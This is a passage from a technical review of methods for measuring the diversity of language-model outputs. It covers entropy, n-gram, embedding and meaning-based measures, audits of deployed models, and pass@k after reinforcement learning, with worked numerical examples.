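Evenness is more useful for a small set of categories, such as the genres of a model's stories, than for tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the maximum entropy is 11.5 nats per token, so a story with 1 nat per token has an evenness of 0.09. A value this low need not indicate collapse, since a text with an evenness near 1 would be a random string of tokens. When two models share a vocabulary, dividing by log K rescales both entropies equally and adds no information to the comparison.

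K must be the number of categories that could occur, not the number that appear in the sample. Suppose there are ten genres and a model writes only romance and crime, half the time each. With K = 10, evenness is 0.30. With K = 2, it is 1, which doesn't reflect the eight missing genres.

Go and colleagues use the length-based version. In their list of metrics, they describe normalised entropy as a measure of diversity "normalized by number of tokens" and cite *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* by Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996). According to its abstract, that paper presents a method for building statistical models using the principle of maximum entropy, with examples from language processing. It covers fitting models rather than measuring the diversity of generated text, so citing it does little to explain how entropy was divided by length. A written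 formula or the evaluation code is more useful.

### Access to probabilities and differences between tokenisers

Both estimates need token probabilities, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. An online service that returns the log-probability of each sampled token provides enough information for the log-probability estimate, but exact next-token entropies require more than a list of the few most likely tokens. If a service returns only text, neither estimate is possible.

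Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measure a different kind of entropy, using only the texts. They build a matrix of similarities between all pairs of texts and divide it by the number of texts. Its eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities, so their entropy can be calculated. The exponential of that entropy is n if the n texts are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are identical. To account for the prompts, Wu and Farnia multiply each similarity between outputs by the similarity between the corresponding prompts, compute the entropy of the resulting matrix, and subtract the entropy of the prompts alone. This method needs only one output per prompt, so it also works for ordinary training text.

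They took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three families of open models and compared the real continuations, two to four tokens long, with the models' own. The models' continuations were less diverse under every sampling method. With unmodified sampling, the effective number was 297 for OLMo against 339 for its training data, 242 against 263 for Pythia, and 239 against 260 for GPT-Neo. This is some evidence that models' output is slightly too narrow even before fine-tuning, though the continuations tested were very short.

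The similarity-based measure mixes variation within a prompt with variation between related prompts, because it counts similar openings with different continuations as variety. Scores of about 300 therefore do not mean that OLMo has about 300 continuations for each opening. When OLMo always chose the likeliest token, so that each opening had exactly one continuation, the score was still 219, whereas ordinary conditional entropy would be zero, which is an effective number of 1.

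Differences between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, make entropy per token hard to compare across models, even when the probabilities are available. Suppose two models have the same distribution over texts of 300 characters, with a sequence entropy of 60 nats, but one tokeniser splits each text into 75 tokens and the other into 100. The entropy per token is 0.8 nats for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and the branching factors are 2.2 and 1.8, although readers would see no difference between the models. With the distribution over texts held constant, longer tokens raise the branching factor, although Yang and colleagues say they tend to lower it. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 nats per character for both models.

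Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model avoids the problem, because the two normally share a tokeniser. The ratio of their branching factors depends on which tokeniser they share, although Yang and colleagues treat it as independent. If a base model has a branching factor of 4 and its aligned version 2, a tokeniser that produced twice as many tokens would give 2 and 1.4, and the ratio would drop from 2 to 1.4. The ratio of the two entropies per token would be 2 in both cases, so that is the ratio to compare across model families.

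### Wording and meaning

Entropy treats two texts as different if they differ in a single token. If each text has one meaning, sequence entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning}).$$

The last term is variety of wording. Suppose one model expresses a single idea in 1,000 ways and another expresses 20 ideas in 5 ways each, with all of each model's texts equally likely. Their sequence entropies are 6.9 and 4.6 nats. If the texts are equally long, normalised entropy ranks the model with one idea as more diverse.

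The formula gives a one-sided test. The entropy of meaning cannot exceed the entropy of the text, so a very low sequence entropy proves that the model expresses few meanings. This is useful for short answers, but the limit is too loose to help with longer texts. Even with a branching factor of only 1.2 throughout, the effective number of 300-token texts is $1.2^{300}$, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$. Low entropy per token in a model that writes long texts therefore does not show that the model repeats itself, and certainly not that it has lost a particular kind of text.

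It is still unclear how well normalised entropy predicts variety of meaning. Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with distinct-n, the share of word sequences in a sample that are distinct. The correlation was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task, strongly negative for others and absent for the rest. Distinct-n measures wording, not meaning, and is sensitive to length, so this result does not settle the question. Yang and colleagues leave the relation between the branching factor and semantic diversity for a given prompt to later work.

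Lower normalised entropy is also not conclusive evidence of less varied text. Go and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to use a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks", by minimising one of several divergences from a target distribution. The models tuned with reverse KL tended to have lower normalised entropy than the others, but their sentences were not significantly less diverse. The measures of sentence diversity may have been too coarse to detect a real difference.

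## Measuring variety from the texts alone

Measures that use only the texts work on closed chatbots and on human writing, where token probabilities are unavailable. Some compare texts by their words, others by their sentences or meanings. To see how the measures differ, suppose a model produces three samples, "the cat sat" twice and "a dog ran" once.

### Counting words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a body of text that differ from one another:

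$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The three samples contain nine words in total, six of them different, so the pooled distinct-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Computing distinct-1 for each text and averaging the results gives 1, because no text repeats a word. The per-text average detects looping within a text, but a model that writes the same story every time can still get a perfect score.

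Pooled distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. If the model writes six samples in the same proportions, distinct-1 drops from 6/9 to 6/18. A model that writes longer texts therefore looks less varied than one that writes short ones. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, one of the measures that Kirk and colleagues used, is meant to correct this. It divides the number of different n-grams, $N_d$, by the number that would appear on average if all C n-grams were random draws from V equally likely ones:

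$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N_d}{V\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The correction is only partial, because real words are far from equally likely. If a vocabulary has 50,000 words and each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as in natural language, random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 words contain about 590 and 3,930 different words. Distinct-1 falls from 0.59 to 0.39, and the adjusted version still falls from 0.60 to 0.43. Scoring the same number of words from each model is safer, although it means using fewer texts from the model with longer texts.

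Self-BLEU comes from machine translation. BLEU scores a translation by how many of its n-grams also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Self-BLEU treats the model's other samples as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\{x_j : j\neq i\}\big).$$

A high value means low diversity. In the example, each copy of "the cat sat" scores 1 and "a dog ran" scores 0, so the average is 0.67. The calculation uses one- and two-word sequences because the texts are too short for the usual four. Some researchers use one reference at a time and average over pairs, which gives 0.33 for the same texts. The version with all the references tends to rise with the number of samples, since every extra sample is another chance of a match. Comparing models therefore requires the same K for each.

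All these measures treat paraphrases as variety. A model that makes one point in fifty different wordings gets a good score.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show how to turn any measure of similarity between two texts, s, into a measure of diversity. They average the similarity over all pairs and reverse the sign:

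$$D = -\binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j} s(x_i,x_j).$$

The simplest choice of s is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. In the example, one pair in three is identical. The share of identical pairs is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability for any number of samples, but it is of little use for long texts. If two samples had an independent 90% chance of agreeing at each token, ten-token texts would be identical 35% of the time and 100-token texts 0.003% of the time. Longer texts therefore make a model look more varied on this measure, although they make it look less varied on distinct-n.

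For longer texts, researchers usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated, and the embedding distance is 1 minus that similarity. Embeddings are much less sensitive to wording than n-grams, but a small change that reverses the meaning may barely change them. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found a similarity of 0.94 between a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one denying it.

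An inference classifier is better suited to catching such reversals. It takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction score gives each pair +1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 otherwise, then averages these values. In the example, the identical pair scores −1 and the other two pairs score 0, for an average of −0.33.

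Unrelated texts also score 0, however varied they are. Sixteen stories on different subjects would get 0, while a model that answered "yes" eight times and "no" eight times would get 0.07, because 64 pairs of its answers contradict each other and only 56 match. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made no meaningful difference on a measure of this kind, which is therefore weak evidence that the summaries stayed equally varied in meaning.

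The Vendi Score uses the whole table of similarities instead of its average. It is the calculation on which Wu and Farnia's measure builds. With S for the K × K matrix of similarities between texts, and $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of S/K,

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

If the two different texts count as wholly dissimilar, the matrix for the example is

$$\frac{S}{K}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

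The matrix has eigenvalues 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is 1.89. The score can be interpreted as an effective number of texts only if unrelated texts have a similarity of 0. If the cat and dog texts had a similarity of 0.7, the score would fall to 1.47. Fifty texts with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score 5.8, even if all fifty expressed different ideas.

### Grouping texts by meaning

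The most direct approach is to sort the texts into groups with the same meaning and measure how evenly they fall into the groups. Semantic entropy puts two texts in the same group if an inference classifier finds that each implies the other. With $p_c$ for the share of texts in group c,

$$H_{\text{meaning}} = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

When texts are grouped by meaning, the entropy over the groups estimates variety of meaning and ignores variety of wording. Researchers who have token probabilities can use them to weight the groups, and others can count the texts in each group. The example has two groups and an entropy of 0.64 nats, which is equivalent to an effective number of 1.89 groups.

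Mutual implication is a strict test, because if two texts differ only by one added detail, the longer implies the shorter but the shorter does not imply the longer, and they fall into separate groups. With paragraphs and stories, this would put almost every sample in its own group. Wright and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each response into single claims and then grouping the claims.

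They also had a language model compare their grouping with one based only on embeddings. Their method scored 4.17 out of 5 for how well the claims in a group belonged together, and the embedding method scored 3.48, on a scale starting at 1. But their method left out claims that belonged in a group 13.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for embeddings. Grouping by implication therefore tends to overstate diversity, while grouping by embeddings tends to understate it.

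In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To sort answers into classes of equivalents, a program compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing class and starts a new class if none matches. Their score, distinct$_k$, is the number of classes among k answers.

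The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the 100 remaining pairs. If each comparison had an independent 21% chance of error, ten equivalent answers would form about two classes on average, and ten entirely different answers would form about five. The real errors must distort the counts less than that, because the models' averages range from 1.76 to 6.74. Still, a difference of a few tenths between two models means little.

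The number of classes also doesn't reflect how common each one is. A set of nine river metaphors and one thief metaphor has a distinct$_{10}$ of 2, and so does a set with five of each, but their effective numbers are 1.4 and 2 respectively.

The table shows the value of each measure for the three short texts, assuming that "the cat sat" and "a dog ran" are completely dissimilar and neither imply nor contradict each other.

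| Measure | Value | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-1, averaged over texts | 1 | Misses repetition from one text to the next |
| Distinct-1, pooled | 0.67 | Counts paraphrases as variety; falls with the amount of text |
| Self-BLEU | 0.67 | Counts paraphrases as variety; rises with the number of samples |
| Share of identical pairs | 0.33 | Misses near-copies |
| Average embedding distance | 0.67 | Misses small changes that reverse the meaning |
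| Contradiction score | −0.33 | Misses variety among unrelated texts |
| Vendi Score | 1.89 | Inherits the faults of the similarity measure |
| Number of meaning groups | 2 | Ignores how common each meaning is |
| Effective number of meaning groups | 1.89 | Depends on the rule for grouping |

### Agreement with human judgement

In the first of two tests, Tevet and Berant had language models write ten responses to each prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, then checked how closely each measure's ranking followed the temperature. Distinct-n did best or tied for best on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91. Crowd workers' diversity ratings had lower correlations with temperature, from 0.69 to 0.81.

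The second test separated content from wording. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For example, if someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, the first set might include "pretty much everything" and "nothing, really", while the second might say "not much" in five different ways. The next table shows how often each method could tell the two kinds of set apart with the best possible cut-off, where guessing would be right half the time.

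| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending a story | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replying to a comment | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Continuing a three-word prompt | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings came much closer to the human raters than distinct-n did. But the sets were extreme cases, and a measure that can tell five different answers from five paraphrases of one answer may still fail to tell a set with six ideas from one with eight.

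Tevet and Berant conclude from the two tests together that temperature mainly changes a text's form, not its content. The argument is indirect, and the quality of the responses may have confounded it. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses. The researchers told the crowd workers to ignore quality, but at high temperatures some responses were barely grammatical.

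Later tests give a less clear ranking. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses for similarity of meaning and of form. The ratings of meaning had a rank correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity, 0.54 with BLEU, and 0.61 with a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence using the same embedding model. With only 90 pairs, the margins of error overlap. For form, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.14, too low to distinguish from chance, and the best predictor was whether both responses used lists.

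Word overlap tracked meaning at least as well as embeddings here, even though it failed Tevet and Berant's content test. It probably failed that test because the workers deliberately varied the wording of a fixed meaning. Chatbots are not instructed to do this, so two responses that share many phrases usually share content as well. However, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU and two related measures diverged from human judgements of whether two answers were equivalent.

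A language model can also be asked to rate diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that such ratings agreed with expert annotators 80.6% of the time on a task of writing sentences about everyday situations. That is close to the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' trained classifier, though the two figures come from different tasks. Neither method is accurate enough to replace reading some of the samples.

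### Audits of deployed models

Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a prompt fell into 1.76 classes on average, and GPT-4o's fell into 2.88. Smaller models tended to produce more classes. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion.

Some of the small models' variety has little value. The most varied model, Llama-3.2-1B, averaged 6.74 classes. But on a second score, which is based on the quality of each new answer and gives no credit for repeats, it got 2.81 out of 10, less than GPT-4o's 3.27.

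The best-known audit is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the embeddings of the responses in two dimensions. Two regions stood out, a large one of responses comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The paper also tested the models on 100 open-ended prompts based on real requests to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

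Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the description of two clusters in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They obtained responses to the metaphor prompt from 43 of the models in the original project and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The labels were a river for 90.2% of responses, a thief for 4.5% and weaving for 3.3%. Three clustering methods applied to the embeddings found 42, 5 and 4 clusters, so the number of clusters depends heavily on the method. The labels are easier to interpret, and they show one dominant metaphor with a long tail of rare ones, which is more concentrated than two clusters of similar size would be.

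Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is to the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues mention that responses to different prompts have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high, although they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

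Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the embedding-based scores without clearly producing more ideas. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The instruction raised the participation ratio from 13.8 to 44.8, meaning that the embeddings spread in more directions. The effective number of ideas, calculated from a language model's labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels are also imperfect, because the labelling model could not classify many of the more unusual responses.

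Wright and colleagues measured the variety of information in model responses. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompt templates per topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims that imply each other, and computed the effective number of groups. The result therefore describes variety across different prompts on one topic, not across repeated samples for one prompt.

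Samples of equal size would have been unfair to the more varied models, whose rare claims take longer to appear. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated coverage, the share of a model's claims that belong to groups already in the sample:

$$\text{coverage} = 1-\frac{(n-1)\,f_1^{2}}{n\,\big(2f_2+(n-1)f_1\big)}.$$

Here n is the number of claims, $f_1$ the number of groups with one claim and $f_2$ the number with two. In the cat-and-dog example, n is 3, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, and the estimate is 0.83. The researchers then removed claims at random from each model's sample until all the models had the same coverage.

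The top 40 pages from a Google search contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic on average. The most varied model, GPT-5, produced 2,621. The search results were therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's output, and GPT-5's output was 15.7% less diverse than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly says GPT-5 was 18.7% less diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results had lower coverage than the models' samples.

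Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. It was also higher when the models could draw on retrieved web pages, and in smaller models than in larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same claims. Errors could also contribute to this difference, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

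When Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average embedding similarity, most of these patterns disappeared. Retrieval and model size made no visible difference, and scores changed little over time except in two models, so a researcher using only embeddings would have concluded that diversity was largely unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures on 18 models, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They drew at least 30 responses per model for each of 279 prompts and compared three average distances: between responses from the same model, between responses from different models, and between random pairs across all prompts and models. They combined these in a normalised similarity:

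$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

N is 1 if two models' responses are as close to each other as one model's own responses are, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. It was 0.91 for embedding similarity, 0.34 for BLEU, and about 0.1 for the way responses open and close. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

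The conclusion depends partly on the random pairs. The responses in these pairs mostly answer different prompts, so their embeddings are far apart and N is high. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this weakness in the earlier study. Responses from different models were 74% further apart than responses from the same model in raw embedding distance, but only 12% further apart in raw BLEU distance. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

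The comparison over time uses raw distances and so avoids the problem. It covers five families of open-weight models, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17, so texts from the same model are more alike in newer models. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14.

The measures of meaning disagreed. Between models, embedding distance fell by 10.0%, while the distance based on matching sentences rose by 9.6%. Preference training also made Olmo 3's and Tülu 3's answers more similar in meaning but less similar in form, as measured by their use of headers.

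### Homogeneity without a target

The audits establish that many users receive similar answers, which matters to anyone worried about the range of ideas in circulation. Whether the models have collapsed depends on how varied the answers should have been. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. If the target is human writing, the 43 models are close to it if nine people in ten would also choose a river, but have lost most of the variety if only three in ten would. Dividing the models' collision probability by the human one would help to settle this, but the human figure is missing. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

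Two of the audits do have an outside reference. Zhang and colleagues had eight people answer 100 of the prompts, and the people's answers varied more than those of most models. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so people in general probably vary more. This comparison is the best evidence in these audits that models' answers vary too little on prompts where human variety is the aim. The search results used by Wright and colleagues are a weaker standard, because they come from many authors and include any false claims on the pages, and a chatbot's developers may not want to reproduce that range.

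Similarity between models is an even poorer guide. Two models that both match the four-answer target exactly will give the same answer 30% of the time, which is also how often each agrees with itself. An auditor would conclude that they are completely homogeneous, although neither has lost any variety. If one model instead gives A with probability 0.97 and another gives B with probability 0.97, with the remaining answers at 0.01 each, both have collapsed. But they agree with each other only 2% of the time, which looks like healthy variety.

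These comparisons of finished chatbots also don't show whether fine-tuning caused the narrowness. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes.

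## Measuring quality and removing the effect of fewer errors

As the four-answer example showed, diversity can fall because a model makes fewer errors. To separate this effect from a loss of good texts, a researcher has to score the quality of each text.

### Ways to score quality

A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known solution or runs code on test cases. It ignores style and gives the same result every time, but it checks only part of what makes an answer good. In mathematics, for example, it accepts a correct number that comes from faulty reasoning.

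Researchers measure the quality of stories and advice with a reward model or a judge, a language model that rates a text or picks the better of two. The reward model used in training is a poor choice because training has already pushed the language model towards whatever that reward model scores highly, including texts it overrates. Judges may also favour one polished style, in which case a model that always writes in that style scores well partly because its output lacks variety.

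A fourth option is perplexity under another model, on the theory that good text is text a capable model finds likely. This score depends directly on diversity. If r is the scoring model, the average negative log-probability it gives to samples from π is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[-\log r(x)\right] = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,r).$$

The first term is the entropy of the model under test. When that entropy falls, perplexity falls too, unless the divergence from r rises by at least as much. Suppose r matches the target in the four-answer example, where all four answers are equally good. Samples from the target have a perplexity of 3.6. Samples from the collapsed model, which gives A 97% of the time, have a perplexity of 2.6, so the collapsed model looks better than a perfect one. If the model had collapsed onto D instead, its samples would have a perplexity of 9.7.

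The problem is worst when the two models are related. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from an RL-trained version of it for each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under the base model, the perplexities of the RL model's responses matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues use this as evidence that the base model could have written the RL model's responses. This is a reasonable use of perplexity, although two problems are very few. But if perplexity were used as a quality score, the RL model would score better whether or not its answers were right.

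The safest way to measure quality is to score each text independently of the model's other samples. Zhang and colleagues' second score, which gave no credit for repeats, suits someone who wants ten useful answers, but a low value could mean either bad answers or repeated ones.

### When fewer errors look like collapse

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends measuring semantic diversity only in texts that meet a basic quality standard, because noisy or irrelevant content also raises the score.

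Suppose a problem has two correct strategies. The base model uses each 25% of the time and spreads the other 50% evenly over five wrong answers. The tuned model uses each correct strategy 50% of the time. Entropy falls from 1.84 to 0.69 nats, and the effective number of answers falls from 6.3 to 2, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

With c for the probability of a correct answer, the entropy splits into three parts:

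$$H = H(\text{correct or not}) + c\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-c)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The parts are 0.69, 0.35 and 0.80 nats for the base model and 0, 0.69 and 0 nats for the tuned model. The entropy among correct answers, $H_{\text{correct}}$, is 0.69 nats for both.

A researcher with a verifier and token probabilities can estimate that quantity from ordinary samples:

$$H_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(x) \mid x \text{ correct}\right] + \log c.$$

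For the base model, each correct answer contributes 1.39 nats, and log 0.5 subtracts 0.69. Dividing the result by the average length of the correct texts gives a normalised entropy for them alone. If the texts are 300 tokens long and half are correct, log c changes it by only 0.002 nats per token. Averaging next-token entropies over the correct samples doesn't work, because the entropy at each step includes continuations that lead to errors.

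### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues applied a similar separation to 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, and six, called RL-Zero, were trained directly from it with RL. Three came from the Think line, which was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions generated by two reasoning models, then with DPO, then with RL. The other three came from the Instruct line, which started from the Think model after SFT and went through the same stages with data from a wider range of sources.

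The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and contested questions. The researchers drew 16 samples per prompt, for 500 prompts in most tasks. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
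| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | one stage only | 93% |

The Instruct line's SFT figure combines the 62-point loss the model inherited from Think with the 24 points it regained when it trained on the broader data. The averages also don't show the large differences between tasks. On school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points and RL then cut it by 37.

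Diversity of vocabulary often moved in the opposite direction to diversity of meaning. In the Think model's stories, the adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express the same content in varied words. They describe lexical diversity as stable or rising, but for the final Think model it rose on ten tasks and fell on five, including school mathematics and both code-writing tasks. Some of the rise in stories may reflect less looping within each text. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36 rather than 0.23.

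High quality and low diversity occur together most clearly in the stories. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. Over the same training, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons.

It is hard to say how much of this was a loss of good stories. The base model lost nearly every comparison, so some of its variety probably came from stories that strayed from the prompt or became incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's results as supplementary because judges have known limitations on creative work. A Vendi Score of 2.6 doesn't mean the model writes only two or three plots, since stories with different plots can have similar embeddings. The tuned stories are more alike, but we can't tell from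 these scores which kinds of story disappeared.

### Splitting the drop

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance twice, once among all 16 outputs and once among the correct ones. The share of the drop that persists among correct outputs is

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{correct}}(\text{tuned})}{D_{\text{all}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{all}}(\text{tuned})}.$$

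They report that, after removing the effect of fewer errors, 83% of the drop in diversity remains on IFEval, a test of following instructions about format, and 57% to 64% remains on mathematics. On code, 38% remains for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. Errors therefore made up most of the lost diversity only on the code tests.

The exact percentages are doubtful. For the Think model on MBPP, the published average distance fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all outputs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. This implies that 65% of the drop remains among correct outputs, rather than the reported 38%. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct on MBPP, and 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct on IFEval. A different method of averaging may explain the discrepancy, but on these figures most of the MBPP drop came from correct programs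 becoming more alike.

Distance among correct outputs can be measured only for prompts with at least two correct outputs, so each model's average can cover a different set of prompts. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model solved 14% of the 164 problems within 16 attempts. Its average therefore covers at most 23 problems, probably the easiest ones, where working programs may look alike. This makes the estimate of under 10% weak. A better comparison would use only problems that both models solve at least twice.

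Embeddings trained on ordinary prose are also a crude way to compare programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the grammatical structure of working programs instead, the average distance on MBPP fell from 0.93 to 0.59 for Think and to 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think but not for Instruct.

IFEval counts a response as "correct" if it obeys constraints on its format, so a rambling response can pass. Some of the variety that disappeared among "correct" responses may have been bad writing, so the 83% is better read as an upper limit on the loss of good responses, at least by the paper's method of calculation.

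The number of correct outputs can also distort the comparison, because the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of texts. On school mathematics problems, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, and the tuned models gave up to 15. The Vendi Score among correct answers still fell from 1.7 to between 1.3 and 1.6, so the real loss of diversity was probably larger than these scores show. Drawing the same number of correct answers from each model removes the distortion, as does averaging over pairs of answers.

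### Success within k attempts

Researchers often judge the range of a reasoning model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If a researcher draws n samples for a problem and c of them are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement are all wrong. With 4 correct samples out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or 0.73.

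Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the tuned model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the tuned model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, code and questions about images. They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The next table shows results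 over one training run, measured on 821 held-out problems from the same source as the training problems and 500 from another source.

| Model | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
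| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Longer training reduced the number of problems the model could solve here, but the effect early in training was small and sometimes positive. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500. The claim that base models consistently outperform RL-trained models at large k is therefore too strong.

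The starting model had already solved almost every problem that the RL version solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and the RL version solved 19, all among those 23. On a selection of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

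They also tested whether low entropy explained the difference by raising the RL model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On one competition benchmark, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. This fits the earlier finding that a higher temperature makes bad tokens more likely as well as neglected good ones.

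The main objection is that enough attempts will produce a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the crossover with ordinary pass@k on mathematics, then introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is also correct. Manual inspection showed that base models frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The RL models scored well even when an attempt had to pass all of several checks.

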